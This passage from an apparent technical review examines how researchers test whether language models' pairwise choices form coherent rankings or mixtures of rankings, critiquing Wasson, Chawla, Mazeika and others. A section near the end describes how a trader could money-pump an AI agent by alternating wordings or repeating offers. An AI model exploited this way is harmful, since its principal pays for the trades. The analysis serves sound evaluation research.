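The 47 sets that failed the mixture test were not necessarily chaotic. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, and A over C with probability 0.95. It almost always follows the ranking ABC, but a mixture of rankings would need p(AC) to be at least 0.98, so the model fails. At least three of the sets that passed the 0.9 test failed the mixture test. When every choice follows one ranking with probability 0.9 or more, no triangle inequality can fail by more than 0.1, so these failures may be small.

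Wasson and colleagues tested exact membership, which shows whether a set passes but not how far outside it falls. Because token probabilities have no sampling error, even a very small violation counts. Slight unevenness is most likely to break the inequalities when probabilities are near 0 or 1, and averaging moves them away from those extremes. A firm but slightly uneven chooser can therefore fail when tested separately and pass after averaging, even if its choices were never seriously disordered.

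The models also answered without reasoning first. Reasoning might make their choices more consistent, but it may not change many of them. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These were yes-or-no verdicts, not choices between two wrongs, but if the 9% rate carried over, reasoning would change about two of the 21 choices in a set, enough to create or remove a cycle.

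### A stable tendency or an artifact?

Averaging might also reveal a real tendency. If a model generally treats physical harm as worse than disloyalty, but the details of particular stories sometimes reverse its choice, an average over many stories should show that tendency more clearly than any one block.

Random majorities would form a ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time, so something systematic must lie behind the four averaged rankings. Wasson and colleagues stress that none of the four matches any of the separate rankings. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's detailed results show GPT-5.2's averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. An exact match is also a strict test, because there are 5,040 possible rankings. DeepSeek and Grok each have a separate ranking that differs from the averaged one on a single pair.

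A better check is to count the pairs on which each separate ranking agrees with the averaged one. Their published rankings give these results, where unrelated rankings would agree on 10 or 11 of the 21 pairs:

| Model | Agreement in the original order | Agreement in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16 to 21 pairs | 15 to 21 pairs |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17 to 19 | 16 to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 to 19 | 1 to 3 |
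| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15 to 20 | 2 to 4 |

For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, this looks like a stable tendency with some variation from story to story. For Gemini and Grok, the average combines two nearly opposite rankings and follows the one from the original order, so it doesn't reflect a single tendency. A person who asks Gemini such a question gets the answer for one order or the other, not the average. The comparison makes the averaged rankings look somewhat more representative than they are, because it leaves out the sets that form no ranking and because each set contributed a twelfth of the average.

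A stable tendency need not be a ranking of moral principles, either. The models may have picked the worse story, whichever principle it breached. The stories came from a collection that people had rated for wrongness, and the ratings within a block differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale. People rated the physical-care story as worse than the loyalty story in every block. Averaged over the six blocks, their ratings put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty are swapped.

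Stronger evidence for a tendency would come from questions left out of the average. If a ranking computed from some of the stories predicted the choices between others, in both orders, the tendency would be real. A simpler check compares two halves of the data, and its results vary widely. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated several political science studies, found that item scores from the two presentation orders correlated at 0.982, so averaging them lost little. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured how far a stated opinion sways a model on each of many questions. In one version of the test on OLMo-3 7B, the results from the two answer orders did not correlate (−0.01), even though the results from two wordings of the opinion correlated at 0.92.

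Changing the whole format of the question is a harder test. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured models' preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. The study used five formats, including a forced choice and a direct question about how much of one outcome was worth how much of another. Hung estimated how well a model's average ranking over five formats would carry over to other formats, and got 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching 0.80 would require averaging over about 38 formats. The estimate uses only five of the eight models tested, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

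A ranking can also be stable across forced choices and still fail to predict other behaviour. In *do llms have desires*, seven models showed coherent preferences when they chose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers then told each model that good work on a writing task would bring about a particular outcome. No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it had preferred, although all of them could improve when told to try harder.

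## Do mixtures of rankings describe language models' choices better than one ranking?

Mixtures of rankings often describe pooled choices better than one ranking does. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture predicted models' choices at least as well as a single ranking in most of their comparisons, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and a hard factual task. But only 13 of the 60 unpooled sets of moral choices that Wasson and colleagues tested fit any mixture. Both results can be right, because a mixture can describe choices better than a single ranking and still describe them badly, and because averaging makes choices easier for a mixture to fit.

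### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

Song and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2025. They gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of gambles, three of them Tversky's, in six display formats. For each of the 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format, they calculated one Bayes factor comparing weak stochastic transitivity with an unrestricted model, which allows any choice probabilities, and another comparing the mixture model with the same unrestricted model.

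Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were clear evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from models trained to chat or follow instructions. The mixture model usually did better than weak stochastic transitivity for every language model except Llama 3 70B Instruct.

That preference for the mixture may partly reflect the pooling of presentation orders. Suppose a model always picks whichever gamble comes first, so that its 20 answers for each pair split 10 to 10. If all choice probabilities are equally likely in advance, the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is exactly 1, because the answers support every pattern of majorities equally. The Bayes factor for the mixture model is close to 20, because a mixture can produce only 5% of all possible combinations of choice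 probabilities, and that 5% includes nearly all the combinations close to 0.5. A model that chose only by position would therefore appear to provide strong evidence for a mixture of rankings.

A model that followed one ranking 20 times out of 20 would give the opposite result. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 8.5. The mixture model would do worse, because more than half of the probabilities that could plausibly produce such answers break a triangle inequality. So which condition does better depends heavily on how decisive the pooled answers are.

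Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, extended the work to 20 models and read the choice probabilities directly from the tokens. They tested each model on 30 sets of choices and averaged the probabilities across the two presentation orders. On average, a mixture of rankings could produce 25.2 of a model's 30 sets at a temperature of 0.2 and 28.1 at a temperature of 2.0. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, with only five or six sets at any temperature.

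The researchers warn that the rise with temperature is probably a mathematical side effect, because a higher temperature moves every probability towards 0.5, where all the triangle inequalities hold. The averaged choices were already indecisive. Only two models, both 70B Llama models trained to follow instructions, had any sets in which one ranking's preferred option had a probability of at least 0.75 in every pair. Such sets were much more common before averaging.

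The 2026 study also included a test closer to the idea of a lasting character, in which twelve of the models saw a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. With the record, the average number of sets whose majorities formed a ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that a mixture could produce fell from 26.4 to 16.7. If a model tends to settle into one character for a whole conversation, the record should have helped to fix which character it was and made the choices look more like a single ranking.

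The results also varied greatly with the order of the questions. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the number of sets that fit a mixture ranged from 0 to 30 across ten orders. This is evidence against lasting characters in these models, but it isn't decisive, because each choice followed a different history and a model could have copied the answer labels in the record.

### Testing seven models against a single scale

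Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks were matters of judgement, in which the models chose the funnier of two jokes or decided whom to sacrifice when a car is out of control. In the other two, which had correct answers, they chose which of two American cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair in eight conditions (four wordings, each in both orders) and answered several times in each. If a model reasoned before answering, the researchers recorded only its final choice.

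Their first question was whether one set of scores plus noise could explain the choices. They began by ordering the items by how often the model chose each one over all the others, a measure called the Borda score. For any three items A, B and C in that order, the deficit is the amount by which p(AC) falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires:

max( max(p(AB), p(BC)) − p(AC), 0 ).

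If p(AB) is 0.6, p(BC) is 0.8 and p(AC) is 0.7, the deficit is 0.1. The test statistic is the average deficit over all sets of three items.

Sampling error alone produces some deficits, so the researchers estimated how large the average deficit would be for a chooser with a single scale. They fitted a curve relating the probability of choosing one item over another to the gap between their Borda scores. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the gap grew and equaled 0.5 when the gap was zero. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with the same number of answers per pair as the real one, and calculated the average deficit in each.

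The real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The researchers then repeated the procedure within each of the eight conditions, which removes any effect of pooling across wordings and orders. In all 27 combinations for which they report results, the real deficits were still significantly larger in every condition, at the 5% level or better.

The excess varied widely. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the median excess over the eight conditions was 0.092, so a typical set of three items fell short by about nine percentage points more than sampling error would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.0002, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

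### What the test rules out

The simulated chooser uses the same curve for every pair, so two pairs with the same gap in scores always have the same choice probability. A chooser with one ranking doesn't have to behave this way. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on the theory of random choice, notes that a consistent ranking requires only weak stochastic transitivity.

For example, a model that picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.95 each, and A over C with probability 0.93, follows the ranking ABC very closely but still has a deficit of 0.02. Deficits also arise if some pairs are easier to compare than others, or if the model is less certain about some options than others, as in Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model, which allows unequal variances.

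Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences, under any independent and identically distributed noise, could explain the violations. The test supports that conclusion for choosers with one scale and one common curve, but it doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking.

The test also uses Borda scores as an approximation to the underlying scores. Suppose a Bradley–Terry chooser faces 50 options, with A scoring 6, B scoring 4, C scoring 0.125 and the other 47 scoring 0. A and B both beat almost everything, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.031, although A beats B with probability 0.88. C's Borda score is also 0.031 above that of the options scoring 0, but C beats each of them with probability only 0.53. One curve can't give both probabilities for the same gap. The approximation could matter for the smallest excesses, but it is unlikely to explain the largest,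 because a chooser with a common curve has no deficits except those due to sampling error.

A preference for certain letters is a more serious alternative. The researchers labelled the two options in each pair with random letters, which their published algorithm draws once per pair and keeps for all eight conditions. If a model tends to answer "A" more than "Q", the option labelled "A" keeps an advantage when the presentation order changes. The advantage differs from pair to pair, so it would create deficits in every condition. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but concentrated on wording and order.

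### A mixture of graded characters

Their proposed explanation is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which they call components. Each component is a graded character in the sense used earlier, with its own score for every option, and it also tosses a coin some of the time. The probability of choosing A over B is

p(AB) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θₖA − θₖB)) ],

where πₖ is the weight of character k, αₖ is the proportion of its answers that are coin tosses, and θₖA is its score for A. If a character tosses a coin 20% of the time and its score for A is 2 above its score for B, it picks A with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80. The coin tosses represent cases in which a model says that it is choosing at random.

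The researchers allowed up to five characters and used a Bayesian method, which starts from prior assumptions and updates them with the data. Their prior for the weights divides the total like a stick broken into pieces, where the first character gets a random share, the next gets a random share of what remains, and so on until the last gets the rest. A setting called the concentration controls how quickly the stick runs out. Their priors for the scores make moderate preferences most likely, with about two-thirds of choice probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, and their prior for the share of coin tosses is centred on one-half.

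The concentration can matter a good deal. With one answer per pair in each condition, the researchers' formula gives an expected number of characters, before seeing any data, of about one for a concentration of 0.1 and about five for 0.5. They tried both values on artificial data. More answers make the prior less influential, but we still need to check whether the number of characters depends on the prior.

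To summarise each fit, they calculated an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). Two equally weighted characters give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 1.38. The results were as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting algorithm did not converge properly:

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
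| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The number of components for each model varies with the subject of the choices. Gemma 4 has one component for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while OLMo has one for half-lives and nearly five for cities. DeepSeek's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the method's maximum of 5, so the data might have supported more components with a higher limit.

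Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task have an effective number of 1.00. A single component of this kind always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so it can't account for any of the violations that the earlier test detected in all eight combinations. One of the eight, OLMo on half-lives, had a median excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study.

### Values or confusion?

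The components are easiest to interpret in the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4's single ranking favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human answers, from the online Moral Machine experiment, split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ranking (rank correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking.

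A mixture makes sense for the human data because many different people gave the answers. It is less clear that one makes sense for language models. Gemma 3 has about two components, but neither matches the main components in the human data, and both are hard to describe as a moral outlook. Under one, for example, pregnant women are spared but a child in a stroller is sacrificed.

The results on factual tasks fit the idea of several value systems less well. Ranking cities by population doesn't involve values, yet four of the seven models had an effective number above 2 on that task. Denver is the country's 19th-largest city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the heaviest component ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5's components also differ widely in where they rank Louisville.

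Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and distinguish it from the pluralism they see in the moral dilemmas. But the same statistical method found both, so finding several components doesn't show whether a model's choices reflect confusion or pluralism. If a model sometimes treats Denver as huge and sometimes as small, an uncertain score for that one city is enough to describe the variation, but a mixture has to use several complete rankings of all 50 cities. Something similar could happen in the moral dilemmas if a model treated one kind of person inconsistently.

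### Predicting choices the mixture had not seen

A mixture of five components has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of 50 options, so it will fit the same data more closely even if the extra components mean nothing. To allow for this, the researchers randomly divided the 1,225 pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four of the groups and predicted the choices in the fifth. They did this five times, holding out a different group each time.

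Holding out whole pairs makes this a demanding test, because a mixture must predict unseen pairs from scores it learned on others and gains nothing by memorising a quirk of one pair. The mixture matched or beat the single-ranking models in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. A preference for certain letters could not easily produce those gains, because each held-out pair had its own randomly drawn letters. This is the best evidence in the study that the choices have a structure that a single Bradley–Terry ranking does not capture.

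The gains on jokes and city populations were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the fits are close to a single component, but their estimates include 4.86 components for OLMo on cities and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes. Extra components can therefore appear without improving prediction much. One likely reason is that thousands of answers make even a slight departure from the Bradley–Terry form detectable, and adding a component is one of the few ways the mixture can fit it.

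The comparison also leaves out an obvious competitor, Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each option its own spread. Both single-ranking models in the study treat every option as equally uncertain and differ only in that one allows coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues' model has 98 free parameters for 50 options and could represent uncertainty about Denver directly. If it predicted the held-out choices as well as the mixture did, there would be little reason to speak of several rankings.

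### What the win counts can identify

The researchers fitted the mixture to counts of how often each option beat each other option. Two sets of characters that imply the same probability for every pair therefore fit the data equally well, however many answers the researchers collect. The Bradley–Terry form narrows the possibilities because it requires each character's probabilities to follow one particular curve.

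Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if two Bradley–Terry characters produced the choices among five or more options, the exact pairwise probabilities almost always determine both sets of scores. Four options are too few because each character has three free scores, which together with the mixing weight make seven unknowns, but there are only six pairs. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

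"Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, calls this generic identifiability, in contrast to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. In one exception, two equally weighted characters have exactly opposite scores, so each option in every pair is chosen with probability 0.5, whatever the scores are. Real data can come close enough to such an exception to make the estimates unreliable.

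The theorem also assumes that two Bradley–Terry characters exist, so it can't show whether they do. Six noise-free characters can produce exactly the same probabilities as two graded ones, as in the earlier example of a cycle. Zhang and colleagues note that other methods avoid some of these difficulties by using several comparisons known to come from the same component. Separate conversations don't provide these.

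Chawla and colleagues' model allows up to five components and coin tosses, which goes beyond what the theorem covers. They tested whether the method could recover the known components used to generate artificial data. Recovery was nearly perfect with one component, got worse with many similar components, and failed when coin tosses dominated. They describe the method as faithful for up to four components, although the artificial data they list had one, two, three or five. The highest estimates in the table, such as DeepSeek's 4.89, are in the range where the method was weakest.

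These checks show that the method can recover components if the choices have the assumed form, but they don't test whether the choices have that form. Similarly, the narrow uncertainty range around DeepSeek's estimate, from 4.86 to 4.91, describes how precisely the data determine the weights if that form is correct. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate several components from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that nothing outside the choice data has yet confirmed the components. They suggest checking whether the models' written reasoning or internal activity differs in ways that match the components.

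### Why so few unpooled sets fit a mixture

The fitted mixture can only produce probabilities inside the linear ordering polytope, because each graded character and the coin toss are equivalent to mixtures of rankings. The coin toss is equivalent to following a ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. If a language model's real choice probabilities lie outside the polytope, the fitting procedure finds an approximation inside it without warning that an exact fit is impossible.

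Such an approximation can easily fit better than a single ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.9. The closest Bradley–Terry model gives each of these preferences a probability of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.16. The closest mixture of rankings gives each a probability of 2/3, with an error of 0.054. The mixture removes two-thirds of the error, although no mixture could have produced these choices. Chawla and colleagues' comparison would therefore favour the mixture, while Wasson and colleagues' test would reject it.

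The two studies also tested different kinds of data. Chawla and colleagues separated the eight conditions when they tested strong stochastic transitivity, but they fitted the mixture to totals pooled over all of them. Averaging can bring choices into the polytope even when those in each condition lie outside it, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Wasson and colleagues' study. Pooling could also create components. In the joke task, for example, one component might partly represent the answers models gave in the role of a comedian. Fitting the mixture to each condition separately would show how many components remain.

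The two methods also differ in how much error they tolerate. Wasson and colleagues tested for an exact fit, up to a numerical tolerance ε whose value their published text doesn't give. If ε is very small, a set of choices fails even when some mixture comes within 0.01 of every probability. A discrepancy of that size would hardly change the result of Chawla and colleagues' method.

The two studies also have no models in common and use different tasks. Some of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, while Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off. Differences in how the models behave could explain part of the gap between the two results, along with the differences in method.

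## What do common coherence scores report when answers are pooled?

Common coherence scores mostly measure whether the pooled majorities fit a single order. They can't show whether the answers came from one ranking or several. A good score does rule out arbitrary answers and widespread cycles, but scores also depend on how different the options are and on details of the calculation that papers don't always give.

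The most influential scores come from Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that cycles fell below 1% in the largest of their 23 models. They used three measures, and later studies have copied them:

- The cycle rate is the share of sampled triples in which the preferences form a cycle.
- Held-out accuracy is how often a single-ranking model predicts the winner in pairs that the researchers left out when fitting it.
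- Average confidence is the average size of the majority, so splits of 90–10 and 10–90 both count as 90%.

The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference compares GPT-4o with a source that answers at random. It gives the cycle rates as logarithms, converted here to percentages:

| Score | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | 33% | 2.5% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
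| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |

A coin has no preference, so its confidence should be 50%. The extra 8.7 points come from sampling error. With 20 answers per pair, the split is rarely even, and the more common answer averages 58.8% of the total. If a model always picked the first option, its answers would split 10–10 over the two presentation orders and it would score 50%, which is lower than the coin's score. Mazeika and colleagues say that such position habits become rarer as models grow, so part of the rise in confidence with size may only reflect the decline of these habits.

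### Two ways to count cycles

One way to calculate the cycle rate is to draw a single answer for each pair in a triple, as in the earlier examples. If the draws are independent and r stands for p(CA), the probability of a cycle is

p(AB) p(BC) r + (1 − p(AB)) (1 − p(BC)) (1 − r).

The two terms cover the two directions a cycle can run. The other way is to find the majority winner of each pair first and then check whether the three results form a cycle.

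Mazeika and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for their method, but the appendix contains no formula. The choice of formula makes a large difference even when the answers are coin flips. Drawing one answer per pair gives a cycle rate of 25%. With 20 answers per pair, counting only strict majorities gives 14%, because 18% of pairs tie. Allowing a tie to count as a link in a cycle gives 40%. The published baseline of 33% matches none of these.

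The table below shows the scores for four sources, calculated with three options and exact probabilities. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which the best single ranking correctly predicts the winner.

| Source | Cycle rate from single answers | Cycle rate from majorities | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with 10% slips | 9% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Three equally weighted Condorcet characters | 33% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
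| Coin flips | 25% | All ties | 50% | 50% |
| A true cycle | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

If we look only at which option wins a majority in each comparison, the pooled answers of the three consistent characters look the same as those of a single chooser that always follows a cycle. Average confidence is highest for the chooser that always follows the cycle, so decisiveness alone does not show coherence. Mazeika and colleagues accept this and note that decisive preferences could still be randomly arranged.

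Accuracy is a stricter test when it is measured on pairs held out of the fit. A ranking fitted to two of the three pairs in a true cycle always mispredicts the third.

GPT-4o's reported average confidence of 90.3% and cycle rate of 2.5% are close to what one graded ranking would produce. A chooser with such a ranking should slip more often between close options. For example, if p(AB) is 0.80 and p(BC) is 0.92, a Thurstone model with equal spreads gives p(AC) = 0.988. These three probabilities have an average confidence of 90.3% and a cycle rate from single answers of 2.5%, the same as GPT-4o's figures. If the chooser instead slipped with the same probability e on every pair, its cycle rate would be e(1 − e), which is 8.8% at the same average confidence.

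### How accuracy can hide a second ranking

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure the size of the majorities, because Mazeika and colleagues reduce each pair to a winner before comparing it with the prediction. Suppose a character with 70% of the weight ranks 500 outcomes in one order, and a character with 30% ranks them in the opposite order. The heavier character wins every pair by 70 to 30. A single-ranking model that recovers this character's ranking will predict every true majority, and about 97% of the winners in samples of 20 answers, even though 30% of the answers come from a character with the opposite ranking.

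Average confidence would be 70% in this case, which shows that the answers vary. But a single ranking with a 30% error rate would give the same probability for every pair, so all three scores would be identical in both cases.

A second character is harder to notice if it agrees with the first on many pairs. Two characters with unrelated rankings disagree on about half of all pairs. If the second has 19% of the weight, average confidence is 90.3%, the same as GPT-4o's, and accuracy can be 100%. The majority choices contain no cycles, but single answers form a cycle in about 8% of triples. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5% is therefore evidence against such a mixture if the researchers drew single answers, but not if they used majority choices.

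The defence of averaging over presentation orders has the same weakness. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects don't make preferences unsuitable for utility modelling, and that high accuracy after averaging is what matters. But accuracy can be high whenever the averaged majorities form a ranking, as they did for Gemini and Grok in Wasson and colleagues' study, even though the two orders gave nearly opposite rankings.

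### What a cycle rate below 1% rules out

A cycle rate below 1% limits how common majority cycles can be among the sampled triples. Three equally weighted Condorcet characters have a single-answer rate of 33%, so such mixtures can account for at most about 3% of the triples. Any triple with a majority cycle, whatever its source, has a single-answer rate of at least 25%, so majority cycles can account for at most 4%. If the researchers counted majority cycles directly, the limit is 1%.

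Low cycle rates also rule out the idea that a large model's choices are firm but arbitrary. If someone tossed a coin once for each pair and always kept to the result, average confidence would be 100%, but a quarter of the triples would be cyclic and held-out accuracy would be about 50%.

However, a triple chosen at random is often easy to rank. Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes as different as a devastating asteroid impact, a gift of $10 and a gift of a kayak. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five grades of equal size, from terrible to wonderful. Suppose also that it always picked the outcome with the better grade, and chose at random when the grades were the same. A cycle would be possible only when all three outcomes had the same grade, which is true of 3.9% of triples. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of those, so the overall rate would be just under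 1%. Held-out accuracy would be about 90%, and average confidence, measured from 20 answers, about 92%.

These scores are much like GPT-4o's, with fewer cycles. The imagined model has coherent but coarse preferences, since it ranks the grades and is indifferent between outcomes within a grade. But its scores are no reason to trust a fitted ranking of two outcomes in the same grade. Some striking claims about language models' values depend on comparisons between similar outcomes. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted separate utilities for that estimate, so it needs its own evidence of coherence.

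Mazeika and colleagues may have tested triples that were harder than random ones. They fitted utilities to only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, choosing pairs at random at first and then favouring those with similar estimated utilities. If they drew the triples from these pairs, close choices were over-represented, and a low cycle rate is more impressive than the example of the five grades suggests.

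### Later studies that use the same scores

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1. The options were 144 descriptions of how an AI might behave in education, three for each of 48 principles: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs ten times, five in each order. Of 10,000 sampled triples, 22 were cyclic, which Autenrieth reports as 99.78% transitivity, compared with about 75% for random answers.

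Random answers are a weak comparison for such a list. A model that always preferred positive descriptions to neutral ones and neutral ones to negative ones, but otherwise chose at random, would have 97.3% transitivity. GPT-5.1 also did much better than that, so it must have distinguished between descriptions of the same type. Autenrieth measured the reported accuracy of 92.79% on the same pairs used to fit the utilities, so it is a less demanding test than held-out accuracy. Fitting 288 parameters to more than 10,000 pairs should inflate the accuracy only slightly, though.

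The distribution of the answers is better evidence against a second character than any of the scores. In 74% of the pairs, all ten of GPT-5.1's answers agreed, whichever option came first. If two characters with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 had disagreed about a pair, ten independent answers would all have agreed less than 3% of the time. So on most pairs, it is unlikely that a sizeable character disagrees with the majority.

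In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted 28 utility models, one for each combination of seven language models and four kinds of outcome. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000.

| Kind of outcome | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| People of a given religion saved | 0.986 |
| Animals of a given species saved | 0.937 |
| People of a given country saved | 0.934 |
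| Political policies | 0.921 |

Accuracy was highest for religions, where the number of people saved ranged from one to 1,000. For every language model, the top three religious outcomes each saved 1,000 people and the bottom three each saved one. A model that used only the numbers would do well on many of these pairs, so part of the score reflects a preference for saving more lives rather than a ranking of religions.

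Zhou and Ackerman also collected these choices at temperature zero. If a model's token probabilities favour one option by 70 to 30 in both orders, every recorded answer is that option. A minority character would disappear from the data before any pooling.

### From rankings to behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affected how well the models worked, using a writing test like the one described earlier. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In the main comparison, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

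| First prompt compared with second prompt | Share of wins for the first, without ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort, no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task, "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. A larger gap between the two outcomes' utilities didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Telling the models to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations.

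Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. The mixture idea does not easily explain away this result. The character that writes the essay may rank outcomes differently from the pooled ranking, but almost any character would rather save 1,000 people than one. A more plausible objection is that the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real. They didn't ignore it altogether, since they wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, but the worse writing may be a trained reaction to harmful requests.

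The rankings seem to predict other stated choices better than they predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

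### Does a pooled cycle expose a model to a money pump?

Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a money pump on an AI agent at the expense of the person it works for. A cycle in pooled answers is weak evidence of this danger, because the trades have to work on whichever character is answering.

Suppose a model holds A and answers as Condorcet's three characters, weighted equally. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Each swap carries a fee too small to affect the model's choices.

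If one character answers throughout the conversation, the trader can't complete the circuit. The ABC character refuses the first swap. The CAB character accepts C and then refuses B. The BCA character accepts C and then B, but refuses to go back to A. Each character ends up with its favourite option and pays only for swaps to something it prefers.

If the model draws a new character for each offer, it accepts each swap with probability 2/3. The chance that it accepts all three is 8/27, or about 30%, compared with 1/8 if it decided each swap by a coin flip.

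| Source | Chance of completing the circuit in three offers | Average number of offers per circuit if the trader repeats refused offers |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet characters, one per conversation | 0% | Never completed |
| One ranking (ABC) with 10% slips | 8% | 12.2 |
| Coin flips | 12.5% | 6 |
| Condorcet characters, redrawn at each offer | 30% | 4.5 |
| A true cycle | 100% | 3 |

The last column shows that a trader willing to repeat offers can make money from a chooser without cyclic preferences. If the chooser's answers vary independently from one offer to the next, it will eventually accept every swap, even if it has a single ranking and only occasionally slips. Redrawn Condorcet characters lose money faster than a chooser that flips a coin, but the main weakness is that the model can change its answer when it gets the same offer again.

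A trader who controls the wording can do more damage. If one wording brings out a character that prefers A to B and another brings out one that prefers B to A, the trader can alternate between them and get the model to swap the same two options back and forth. A model that favours the first option will accept whatever the trader lists first. Averaging over wordings and orders could hide both weaknesses completely, leaving the model with a perfect transitivity score.

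Buchanan and Foster found that the choices of their 12 models were almost perfectly transitive but still sensitive to presentation. Moving a portfolio to another position or adding a clearly inferior one could change how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. They say that this affects the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent, which should limit the loss from any one swap. A trader who could repeat the swap many times might still profit.

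In a real negotiation, the model would also see its earlier trades, which might or might not help it notice that it was trading in circles. When Song and colleagues showed models a record of their recent choices, fewer sets of majorities formed a ranking.

### One value system, several, or none?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret high coherence scores as evidence that a model has a single value system. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the scores. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages and across different wordings and option labels, so the pooled ranking is not an accident of one wording. Linear probes (simple statistical models trained on a language model's internal activity) also predicted an outcome's utility more accurately in larger models. But the researchers trained the probes on utilities fitted to pooled answers, and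 a mixture of characters would also give each outcome an average standing that a probe could learn. The probes therefore don't show that every answer comes from the same ranking.

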